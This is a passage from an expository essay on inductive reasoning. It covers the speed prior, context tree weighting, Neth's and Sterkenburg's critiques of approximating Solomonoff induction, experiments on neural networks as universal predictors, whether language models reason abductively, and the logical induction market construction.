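Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for data that involve chance, provided that an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n). Let E be the expected number of errors that someone who knew the true probabilities would make in n predictions. The variant is expected to make at most 2D + 2√(E × D) more errors than that, where D grows only as fast as log n. For a deterministic sequence, E is 0, so errors become rarer as n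 grows. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they prove a similar bound only for deterministic sequences and leave open the case where chance is involved. The obstacle seems to be that this prior penalizes length twice, so the copying header contributes about 2^−2n instead of 2^−n to the weight of a string of n coin tosses.

Both priors are computable, but Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and the variant takes doubly exponential time. The variant can't be computable in polynomial time, because a program could then also write Putnam's sequence against it in polynomial time. The variant would lose at least 1 bit at every step of that sequence, but its bound allows only a logarithmic loss. On sequences that a program can write in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time and the variant takes exponential time. Catt and Hutter reduce the computation further by fixing the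 length of the programs, which makes the sum finite.

Penalizing slow programs also assumes that explanations that are faster to compute are more likely to be true. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the only probable continuations of long data under Schmidhuber's prior are those that fast programs compute, because there are too few slow programs to make up for their lack of speed. This penalty weakens the first step of Christiano's argument about reasoners inside the programs, that a program's weight doesn't depend on how long it runs. But the same penalty would apply to an honest program that simulates our own universe.

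### Using a weaker machine

We can also keep the mixture and shorten the list of hypotheses. Schmidhuber suggests combining the forecasts of 1,000 commercial programs for predicting the stock market. With equal weights, the mixture loses at most about 10 bits more than the best program, since 2^10 is about 1,000.

Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, uses a much larger class of hypotheses. In each one, the chance of a 1 depends only on the most recent bits, up to a maximum of D. Each hypothesis is a tree that sorts recent histories into cases, with an unknown chance of a 1 in each case. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might also use the bit before it if the last bit was a 1. Trees with fewer cases get more weight. The number of trees grows extremely fast with D, but they share so many parts that a program can update the whole mixture by adjusting D +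 1 stored values for each new bit.

The mixture does nearly as well as any tree in its class. On 1,000 alternating bits, it loses at most about 14 bits, 3 for finding the right tree and 11 for learning the probabilities in its two cases. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues used the method to build a working approximation to AIXI. Neth cites their system as a concrete approximation to Solomonoff prediction.

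This class is close to Carnap's laws of finite span and has the limitation that Putnam objected to. Whatever the value of D, context tree weighting never learns that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, because the last D colours don't show which position comes next.

### Simple but improbable

On a universal machine, a string with a short program can't be very improbable. A weaker machine may have no short program for the same string, so a simple string can be very improbable on that machine.

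Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, tested how much this matters using bit strings from four sources: a finite state transducer (a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape for storing intermediate work), economic time series from the World Bank, predicted shapes of random RNA molecules, and curves with random coefficients. They estimated each string's complexity with a standard compression measure. They then took 10,000 pairs of strings from each source and guessed that the simpler string was the more probable, choosing at random when the estimates tied. Random guessing throughout would be right 50 per cent of the time.

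| Source | Accuracy when probable strings are drawn more often | Accuracy when all strings are equally likely to be drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Random curves | 82% | 73% |

The true figures in the last column are probably lower for the three sources other than the transducer, because their samples missed many of the rarer strings.

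In the economic data, a 1 means a value was above the average for its series and a 0 means it was below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about 1,000 times as common as a run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the two had the same estimated complexity. Almost any steady growth produces 0s and then 1s, whereas a lone 0 requires one very low value among high ones.

Alaskandarani and Dingle conclude that Solomonoff induction is still valid for such sources but less likely to give the right answer. Their test compares whole strings, so it doesn't measure how well the universal prior predicts a growing sequence. If a short program describes the source, the regret bound limits the total extra prediction loss. But people often use abduction when they have little evidence, and then preferring the simpler hypothesis may be only slightly better than tossing a coin.

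### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's method have an answer to the complaint that it depends on the choice of machine and another to the complaint that nobody can compute it. Neth argues that they can't use both answers. His argument runs as follows:

1. The predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders excuse this because exact universal priors converge as the data grow.
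2. No universal prior is computable. Defenders excuse this because we can use computable approximations.
3. An approximation that guides our decisions has to be a computable probability measure. We couldn't use it if it were incomputable, and it would expose us to certain loss if its probabilities were incoherent.
4. Every computable probability measure gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two such measures may rule out different sequences.
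5. The convergence theorem requires two measures to agree about what has probability 0. Without that, they may disagree for ever.
6. Anyone who relies on approximations therefore can't rely on convergence as well.

Putnam's construction proves the first half of step 4, because a measure that never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2 gives the whole sequence probability 0. But another computable measure can give that sequence a positive probability. In Neth's example, one measure treats every bit as a fair coin toss and the other gives probability 1 to the sequence of all zeros. If the data are all zeros, the first measure keeps giving the next zero a probability of 1/2.

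For example, Ann and Bob could each approximate the small machine's prior by ignoring headers above a certain length and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. Ann's limit is 3 bits, which leaves her only "all zeros" and "fair coin". Bob's is 5 bits, so he also has "alternate". If the data alternate, Bob's probability for the correct next bit is 0.99 after eight bits and keeps rising towards 1, while Ann's is still 1/2 after a million bits.

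Bob could have foreseen this. He initially gave "alternate" a probability of 1/13, so by his own reckoning there was a 1 in 13 chance that he and Ann would never agree. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one person gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to their polarising, that is, to shared evidence driving them towards the greatest possible disagreement.

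The same thing can happen when two people use the same limit on different machines. Suppose one person uses the green machine and another uses the grue machine, both with a limit of 10 bits, and both machines have a short header for a fair coin. "All emeralds are green" takes 5 bits on the green machine but 15 on the grue machine, so the second person's approximation omits it. If the eleventh emerald is green, only the coin hypothesis remains in that approximation, and the second person gives green a probability of 1/2 from then on. With the exact grue prior, the total loss would have been at most 15 bits.

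### Can a defender escape?

A defender could require every acceptable approximation to cover the same class of hypotheses. Two context tree mixtures with the same D dominate each other if both give every tree a positive weight, so they converge whenever the data come from a source in their class. Neth replies that any such class rules out some computable sequences in advance. Using these approximations then requires a substantive assumption about the world in addition to computability, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Subjective Bayesians can accept this because they already think that a prior expresses someone's assumptions and don't claim to have a universal one.

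The speed prior offers a better compromise than this reply suggests. If the 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps generates the data, Filan and colleagues' variant loses at most 1,040 bits over the first million bits. It can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most about 6,800 times in that million, and the proportion shrinks as the data grow. The same reasoning works on any universal machine, with different constants, so two people using different machines will agree on nearly every bit of any sequence that a program can write in polynomial time. This result is weaker than convergence and doesn't cover slower sequences, but it applies to a very wide class and doesn't depend on choosing the same machine.

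Another reply treats the exact prior as an ideal. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, the approximations are only tools for estimating the probabilities we really hold, so it doesn't matter whether they converge. Neth grants that this reply would solve the problem if anyone could hold an incomputable prior. But he finds it plausible that a physical reasoner can only represent and act on a computable prior, in which case the approximation is the reasoner's actual prior.

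Getting closer to an unattainable ideal doesn't always improve our predictions, so we can't rely on such improvement to make the ideal useful. Suppose the data on the small machine are all zeros. After the first zero, an approximation with a header limit of 2 bits gives another zero a probability of 1. Raising the limit to 3 bits lowers this probability to 0.90, and 5 bits lowers it to 0.82. The larger approximations are closer to the full prior but predict these data less well. They would do better on other data, so whether to raise the limit depends on what we expect to see.

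### What counts as an approximation?

Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that, for any computable method of prediction, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits so that the method counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. For example, Laplace's rule never learns an alternating sequence, but we can build a universal machine on which the header 0 runs Laplace's rule and every other header begins with a 1 and is at least 51 bits long. If we limit headers to 50 bits, the approximation is Laplace's rule. We could do the same for a rule that always expects the opposite of whatever has happened most often.

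The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore doesn't exclude any method a computer can run. We could also describe machine learning as moving towards Solomonoff's ideal no matter which methods researchers had developed.

A defender can make the advice more definite by choosing the machine first, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. Sterkenburg adds that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability of the exact priors, and that the theory doesn't show which approximations work better in the short term. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every learning method has a bias and consider which bias suits the problem.

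His objection means that calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff's prior is no evidence that the method works, whether it is Laplace's rule or a trained neural network. The objection does not count against context tree weighting or the speed prior as methods, because each has a guarantee that can be proved without mentioning Solomonoff's prior.

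## Neural networks as approximations: what the experiments show

Context tree weighting has a guarantee because its designers built it as a mixture over a known list of hypotheses. A neural network has no such list and is instead a function with many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the loss on a set of examples. Some researchers nevertheless think that the right training makes a network approximate the universal prior.

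The exact conjecture is that a network trained to minimise log loss on the outputs of random programs will predict almost as the universal prior does. A looser version replaces these outputs with large and varied data, such as the text used to train language models.

The small machine with three headers shows why this might work. If we run it on 2,560 random tapes, about 100 outputs will begin with 0101, and about 90 of those will continue with a 0. To get the lowest average log loss, a predictor must therefore give a 0 a probability of 0.9 after 0101. That is the mixture's prediction, although the predictor never calculates the weight of any hypothesis. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the general relation as

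L(ρ) = H(ξ) + D(ξ ‖ ρ)

L(ρ) is the average total log loss of a predictor ρ on data from the mixture ξ, and H(ξ) is the average total log loss of ξ itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(ξ ‖ ρ), is the extra loss from using ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ gives every string the same probability as ξ.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves that the frequencies in such data converge to the universal prior as the number of samples and the limits on program length, running time and output length all grow. For a network to converge too, it must be able to represent those frequencies, and training must find the right parameters. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic, and the conclusion follows from them almost by definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks come close to the universal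 prior.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes, training each network on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all. Transformers and LSTMs were the most successful. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can use all the earlier symbols in a sequence, while LSTMs read one symbol at a time and update a running memory.

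Nobody can compute the universal prior, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the loss of the ideal predictor that uses it. They took the program that had produced each sequence, removed its unnecessary instructions and calculated its prior probability. If that probability is 2^−60, the ideal predictor loses at most 60 bits. All the networks did better than this limit, which is impressive because they never had access to the programs. But a much shorter program may produce the same output, in which case the ideal predictor's loss is far below the limit. If it would lose only 10 bits, a network that loses 50 beats the limit and is still far from the ideal. The researchers describe the limit as "rather loose".

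In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. This is the best evidence in the study, because it shows that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. However, the mixture covers only laws of finite span. Exact context tree weighting also works at any length, but the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, while the LSTMs continued to do well.

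Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helps with other problems, using 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers transferred best, with a "small increase in accuracy". The researchers infer that the networks had learned a broad set of transferable patterns. A small gain on 15 tasks does suggest that they share some patterns with random programs, but a predictor close to the universal prior would do well on every source with a short program. The researchers accept that they can't guarantee this.

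Even a perfect result would depend on the programming language. The researchers obtained 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they sampled them. This change, like using a biased coin to fill the input tape, still yields a universal prior, but for a different machine. They also note that their machines may not give high probability to the tasks people care about. Human text has an advantage here because people wrote it about those tasks.

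### What a low average loss permits

A trained network always has some excess loss, and Li and Teng bound how much this can worsen its predictions. If the excess is at most 0.01 bits on average, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior, then the extra squared error in the network's predictions, averaged the same way, is at most about 0.007 over the whole sequence.

The guarantee for a single hypothesis is much weaker. Suppose the opening of a deterministic sequence has probability 2^−20, about one in a million, under the mixture. A network could match the mixture everywhere except in the 10,485 bits after that opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. This would add at most 1 bit of loss per step, but only one time in a million, so the average excess loss would still be below 0.01 bits. If the true hypothesis also has a weight of about 2^−20, the exact mixture's total loss on the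 sequence would be only about 20 bits, while the network's would be more than 10,000. In general, the extra loss can be proportional to η/w, where η is the average excess loss and w is the weight of the true hypothesis.

Li and Teng checked and revised their proofs, but they developed and drafted them with AI tools, so the more advanced results need independent checking. Anyone can verify the example above by hand.

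Abduction typically starts from a surprise, which is where this guarantee is weakest. A network could have an excellent average score and still respond badly to evidence like the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data, since the bound then depends on that share and not on their original frequency. This works for rare problems that someone has already identified, but not for hypotheses that nobody has thought of, because examples of them can't be added to the training data.

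They also consider what happens if we train on one universal machine's prior and test on another's. If the two machines' program lengths differ by up to c bits, the error bound includes a term proportional to 4^c × η. For c = 20, 4^c is about a trillion, so the bound is weak, though the actual error may be far smaller.

### Networks with random parameters

Other researchers look for a bias towards simplicity in the network itself, before it learns from any data. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025). They studied Boolean functions, which take several bits as input and return one bit. We can write such a function as a string that lists its output for every possible input, so a function with seven input bits becomes a string of 128 bits.

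Mingard and colleagues chose the parameters of a simple network at random and looked at which functions it computed. The probability P(f) of getting a function f roughly followed

P(f) ≈ 2^−K̃(f)

where K̃(f) is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method that shortens files by exploiting repeated patterns. Functions with regular output strings therefore turned up far more often than functions with patternless ones. Different ways of drawing the random parameters made little difference.

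They suggest that this bias would help explain why networks do well on new data, if real data are simple in the same way. They also treat K̃ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and note a similarity to Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses.

Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to the comparison with Solomonoff. Lempel–Ziv is one computable compressor, and a match with it identifies one particular inductive bias. Every computable predictor has some simplicity bias, so calling this one a stand-in for "the" universal prior explains nothing further. He would rather ask which kinds of data this bias suits.

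Mingard and colleagues note that other measures of complexity give similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of Lempel–Ziv. But practical compressors can all miss the same regularities. With 20 inputs, a function's output string has about a million bits. Suppose those are the first million binary digits of pi. A short program can produce them, so the universal prior gives them far more weight than a patternless string, while Lempel–Ziv can barely compress them. We don't know whether a random network would be closer to the universal prior or to Lempel–Ziv here, and we can't find out by sampling. Even if the program had only 200 bits, its weight would be about 2^−200, so the function would never turn up in a sample.

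They could also reply that they don't need the universal prior. Their explanation of why networks succeed requires only that the bias suits real data, and whether it does is close to the question Sterkenburg wants answered.

### Theoretical arguments

Young and Witbrock argue in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) that transformers approximate Solomonoff's method. They suggest that the shortest program for a string usually contributes most of the string's prior probability, so considering only that program is a reasonable approximation. This is often true of long, regular strings but can be false for short ones, as it was for 01 on the small machine.

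*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a more precise result about training with a penalty on the size of a network's parameters. As tasks become infinitely complex, the network that minimises the loss plus a suitable penalty compresses the data almost as well as the hypothesis that the ideal minimum description length principle would choose. The theorem concerns the best possible parameters, which training may not find. The right penalty depends on the length of the best description, which nobody can compute, although an estimate within a constant factor is enough. Even with the right penalty and the best parameters, the network represents a single hypothesis, so the mixture's regret bound does not apply.

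*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), from the same month, compares the estimated complexity of trained and random parameters in 100 networks. This comparison can show whether training makes the parameters more compressible, but it doesn't directly test the conjecture, which is about predictions.

Achille and Soatto prove that a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning steps can serve as a universal solver, as Levin's search does, for tasks whose solutions a program can check. They measure learning by the time it saves. If the training data share 30 bits of information with a solution, the solver can find it at most 2^30 (about a billion) times faster.

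On this measure, data drawn from the universal prior would leave "precisely nothing to learn". Achille and Soatto's solver is universal before it sees any data, and the outputs of random programs give it no basis for trying some programs before others. Grau-Moya and colleagues start with an untrained network, which still has to learn how to predict such outputs, so their experiments don't necessarily contradict this claim. If both papers are right, training on these outputs can bring a network closer to the universal prior, but it can't learn anything particular to our world from them.

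That is a problem for the looser conjecture about language models. Achille and Soatto point out that these models keep improving as training data grows, which they take as a sign that the source of the data is effectively unlimited in complexity. In their view, much of the models' usefulness comes from knowledge that Solomonoff's prior lacks.

### Do language models reason abductively?

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then pick the battery as the most likely cause. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that this only looks like abduction. In their view, the model reproduces the way people have often explained such problems, without understanding cars or checking whether the explanation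 is true. They add that models tend to offer an explanation even when the evidence doesn't justify one, inventing syndromes and studies if necessary.

The experiments they cite give mixed evidence that language models perform abduction. Models approach human scores on a test in which they choose the hypothesis that best explains a story. But this is weak evidence of abduction, because models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, which Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger investigated in 2024. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 solved some analogy puzzles as well as people, but later researchers found that small changes to the puzzles could make it fail. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson reported in 2025 that models use facts from earlier training data to make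 inferences about new data, which they call "out-of-context abduction". Floridi and colleagues interpret this as matching a new problem to familiar ones.

Their main argument doesn't depend on such failures. They hold that generating likely words from learned associations is not inference about the world, however good the answers are. But predicting only the next symbol doesn't settle whether a system is inferring anything. The universal prior also produces only probabilities for the next symbol, and it does so by weighing every hypothesis in its mixture. The context tree experiment showed that a trained network can match the predictions of such a mixture, but not that the network represents the separate hypotheses, because the researchers compared only predictions.

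Floridi and colleagues also object that language models propose explanations without testing them, but for Peirce testing came after abduction. The origin of the hypothesis raises a harder question. Human writers had already found the explanation in the case of the cold car, so a better test is whether a model can propose a good explanation that nobody has written down. Floridi and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Pareschi in which assistants based on GPT models suggested how a crime might have happened. The investigators considered some of the suggestions new and worth exploring, even if they ultimately proved wrong. Peirce could have counted that as abduction. If abduction means inference to the best explanation, the model must also have accepted a hypothesis because it explained the evidence, and the text of its answer can't establish that.

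## Logical induction: probabilities for a reasoner who cannot deduce everything

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and in the examples so far the reasoner has always known it. In practice, working out what a hypothesis implies can be the hardest part of testing it. Adams and Leverrier could not test the hypothesis of an eighth planet against the sightings of Uranus until they had calculated how such a planet would affect Uranus's motion. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a way to represent this uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016).

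### Uncertainty that no observation can remove

Suppose there are two hypotheses about what controls a lamp, equally probable before anyone looks at it. Either someone tosses a coin and switches the lamp on for heads, or a chip switches it on if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. The lamp turns out to be on. The coin hypothesis gives this a probability of 1/2, and the chip hypothesis gives it 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. By Bayes' rule, the chip hypothesis now has a probability of either 2/3 or 0, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't tell which. It seems reasonable to treat odd and even as equally likely, which leaves the chip hypothesis at 1/2. Calculating the digit then moves its probability to 2/3 or 0, although nobody has observed anything new about the lamp.

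The laws of probability rule out that provisional 1/2. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, the statement that it is even follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every other statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In *Logical Induction*, a talk on the same system, Garriga Alonso (2018) points out that no computable agent can meet the requirement in general. Solomonoff's prior avoids the difficulty only by allowing unlimited computation.

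Allowing a little more computation doesn't help. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) examines probabilities for the sentences of a language that includes arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker requirement covers only the truths that the axioms can prove. A formula can then define the probabilities, but no program can compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues instead let the probabilities change from day to day. A program can compute each day's probabilities, which need to be fully consistent only in the limit.

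Logical uncertainty also bears on the problem of old evidence, which is how evidence already known can support a new theory. Astronomers already knew about the shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein discovered that general relativity implied it. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help to explain how such evidence can support a theory. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own system helps to explain this.

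### A market in sentences

The system starts with a deductive process, a program that adds finitely many established sentences to a list each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A second program, the market, gives every sentence a price between £0 and £1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75p represents a probability of 0.75. P_n(A) is the price of sentence A on day n, as a fraction of £1.

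A trader is a program that places orders each day to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. It is efficiently computable if it writes its instructions for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly.

To value shares before we know which sentences are true, we consider every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it marks each sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on that day's list true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

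The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion weakens the familiar requirement that nobody should be able to guarantee a profit by betting against a rational person. Only a logically omniscient person can meet that requirement, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out only unlimited profits from strategies that are quick to compute.

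A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. Ten shares in A at 20p and ten in B at 30p cost £5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least £10.

### Buying below a set price

Suppose the deductive process will list theorem A on day 100, and the market keeps A's price at 60p. A trader buys one share every day the price is under 80p.

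| End of day | Total spent | Lowest plausible value of the shares | Lowest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £30.00 | £0 | −£30.00 |
| 99 | £59.40 | £0 | −£59.40 |
| 100 | £60.00 | £100 | +£40.00 |
| 200 | £120.00 | £200 | +£80.00 |
| 1,000 | £600.00 | £1,000 | +£400.00 |

Until day 100, A is false in some plausible worlds, where the shares are worthless. From then on, A is true in every plausible world. The trader's net worth never falls below −£59.40 and grows by 40p a day for ever, so the trader exploits this market.

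A rule that switches abruptly at 80p isn't continuous, so a legitimate trader has to reduce its orders gradually as the price rises. It could buy a full share at 79p or less, none at 80p or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. It still gains at least 20p on every full share, so in a logical inductor the price of A can be 79p or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any limit below £1, so the price must converge to £1.

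If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, this trader's possible losses are unlimited, because there is always a plausible world in which all its shares are worthless. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and the price may stay at 60p for ever. But a more cautious trader prevents the price from converging to 0. It buys one share when the price falls below 50p, another when it falls below 25p, and so on. It never spends more than £1 in total, yet if the price kept falling towards 0 it would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth £1 in the worlds where A is true. In the limit, a logical inductor is therefore never certain about any statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

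### Constructing the prices

The definition doesn't show that a logical inductor exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one does by describing a program that calculates the prices.

1. List the traders. The program pairs every possible trading program with every polynomial time limit. On day n, it runs the trading program for as many steps as the limit allows. If no valid order has appeared by then, that trader makes no trade.
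2. Cap their losses. For each trader, the program makes one copy with a budget of £1, another with £2, and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It needs every budget because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. The trader in the table needs £60.
3. Combine them into one trader. The copy of trader k with a budget of £b gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), and trader k doesn't start trading until day k. The weighted losses of all the copies can't exceed £2. If any trader exploits the market, so does one of its copies, and a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gain eventually outweighs £2. The combined trader would then exploit the market too.
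4. Find prices at which the combined trader can't gain appreciably, as follows.

Start with any trial price V for a sentence, and let T be the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the trial prices (negative if it would sell). Adjust the price to

max(0, min(1, V + T))

and do the same for every other sentence that the trader might trade that day. The orders depend continuously on the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is some set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost £1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

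For example, suppose the only trader buys 0.7 − V shares of one sentence, where V is the price in pounds. At a trial price of 50p it would buy a fifth of a share, and the adjustment raises the price to 70p. At that price it buys nothing, so the price stops changing. If the trader instead bought a share whenever the price was under 50p and sold one otherwise, no price would be stable, which is why trades have to vary continuously with price.

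The exact fixed point may not be a fraction, so the program searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most £2^−n on day n. Over all days, these gains add up to less than £1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, and by step 3 no efficiently computable trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a Solomonoff-style approach, and the weighted sum in step 3 resembles Solomonoff's mixture, but it combines betting strategies rather than hypotheses. A trader can make money just by exploiting an inconsistency between two prices, without predicting everything or explaining why a sentence is true. This makes the system harder to interpret as a way of weighing explanations.

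### Patterns ahead of proof

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the system, informally gives the single argument behind the properties of logical inductors. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to exploit the market.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging below 40p and above 60p, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low, sell high and make at least 20p on each swing. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and if A implies B, the limit for B is at least as high as the limit for A. Like the universal prior's predictions, the limiting prices are limit-computable. When sentences describe the bits of an unknown sequence, the limiting prices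 dominate Solomonoff's prior.

Getting theorems right in the limit is easy, though, because we could price every sentence at £0 and raise each theorem to £1 when its proof appears. The more interesting results are about prices before a proof appears.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Let A_n be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each A_n is a theorem, since we can prove it by running the program on that input, but the run may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, even so,

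P_n(A_n) → 1

as n increases. This holds for every sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs. If the price of A_n on day n kept falling below 99p, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect its profit and start again. The paper compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims would begin to trust the later ones too.

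A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will add up to nearly £1 by day n, even if nothing yet indicates which of the three is true.

But the general law, that the output is 0, 1 or 2 on every input, is not a theorem, so its price converges to a value below £1. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that confidence in a universal statement should approach certainty as a reasoner sees more of its instances. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit. A logical inductor therefore becomes nearly certain of each new instance in time, but never of the law. It is more like an astronomer who expects Uranus to stray again next year than one who concludes that there is an eighth planet.

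A similar result holds for the halting problem. If a polynomial-time program can list programs that all stop, the price of "the nth program stops" on day n converges to £1. If the listed programs never stop but the axioms can't prove it, that price may stay above 0. But for any computable function f, the price of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" converges to 0. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, because a logical inductor can still be wrong about any particular program on any particular day.

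### Distant digits and calibration

Some sentences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. Let B_n be the sentence "digit number a(n) of pi is a 7", where a(n) grows so quickly that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true in the long run, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subset with a different proportion of true sentences. Then P_n(B_n) converges to 0.1. Traders would sell if the price were usually higher and buy if it were usually lower. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to £1 or £0. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are this unpredictable, so the limit of 0.1 depends on that assumption.

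Another theorem concerns calibration. If we collect all the sentences that cost about 80p on the day we check them, the proportion that are true approaches 80 per cent, provided that it converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true if one distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50p is reasonable for each, but after a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far will have been true. The theorem then guarantees only that the proportion will keep returning to near the right figure.

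### Prices that depend on prices

The market is itself a program, so there are sentences about its future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property that they call self-trust. For a sequence of sentences that is easy to write down, it is roughly that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

Even if a logical inductor assigns A a low probability today, its probability for A conditional on a later probability above 95% is at least about 95%. Today's probability also approaches the expected value of the later one. Ordinary Bayesians have a similar property when they expect new observations, but a logical inductor's probabilities can also change through further calculation.

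A sentence about its own price can be paradoxical. Let C_n be the sentence "C_n costs less than 80p on day n". Traders would profit by buying it at 60p, because it would then be true, or by selling it at 90p, because it would then be false. The price of C_n on day n converges to 80p and ends up so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 80p it will fall on.

If we replace 80p with 50p, these sentences are Putnam's construction in another form. The pattern of answers is computable, but the prices on day n stay close to 50p. The criterion permits this because no polynomial-time trader can work out the answers soon enough to profit. Logical induction is consistent with Putnam's theorem because it replaces his requirement that a method learn every computable pattern with the weaker requirement that it eventually learn those that an efficient program can generate.

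### No guarantee for any particular day

All these theorems are about the long run. One of them is that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on each of the first million days, and every theorem above would still hold. So the theorems do not fix a price for the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi on the day someone wonders about the lamp. Abduction often involves judging a single case like this by a deadline.

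The paper calls learning timely if the price of the nth sentence is accurate on day n for all sufficiently large n, but it sets no bound on how large n has to be. No program can calculate such a bound in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of £1. To find out whether a sentence is a theorem, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a later day than the program gave for it on which the price was outside that margin. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to something below £1. We could then decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for axioms as strong as Peano arithmetic. As with approximations to Solomonoff's predictions, nobody can tell in general how far today's price is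 from its limit.

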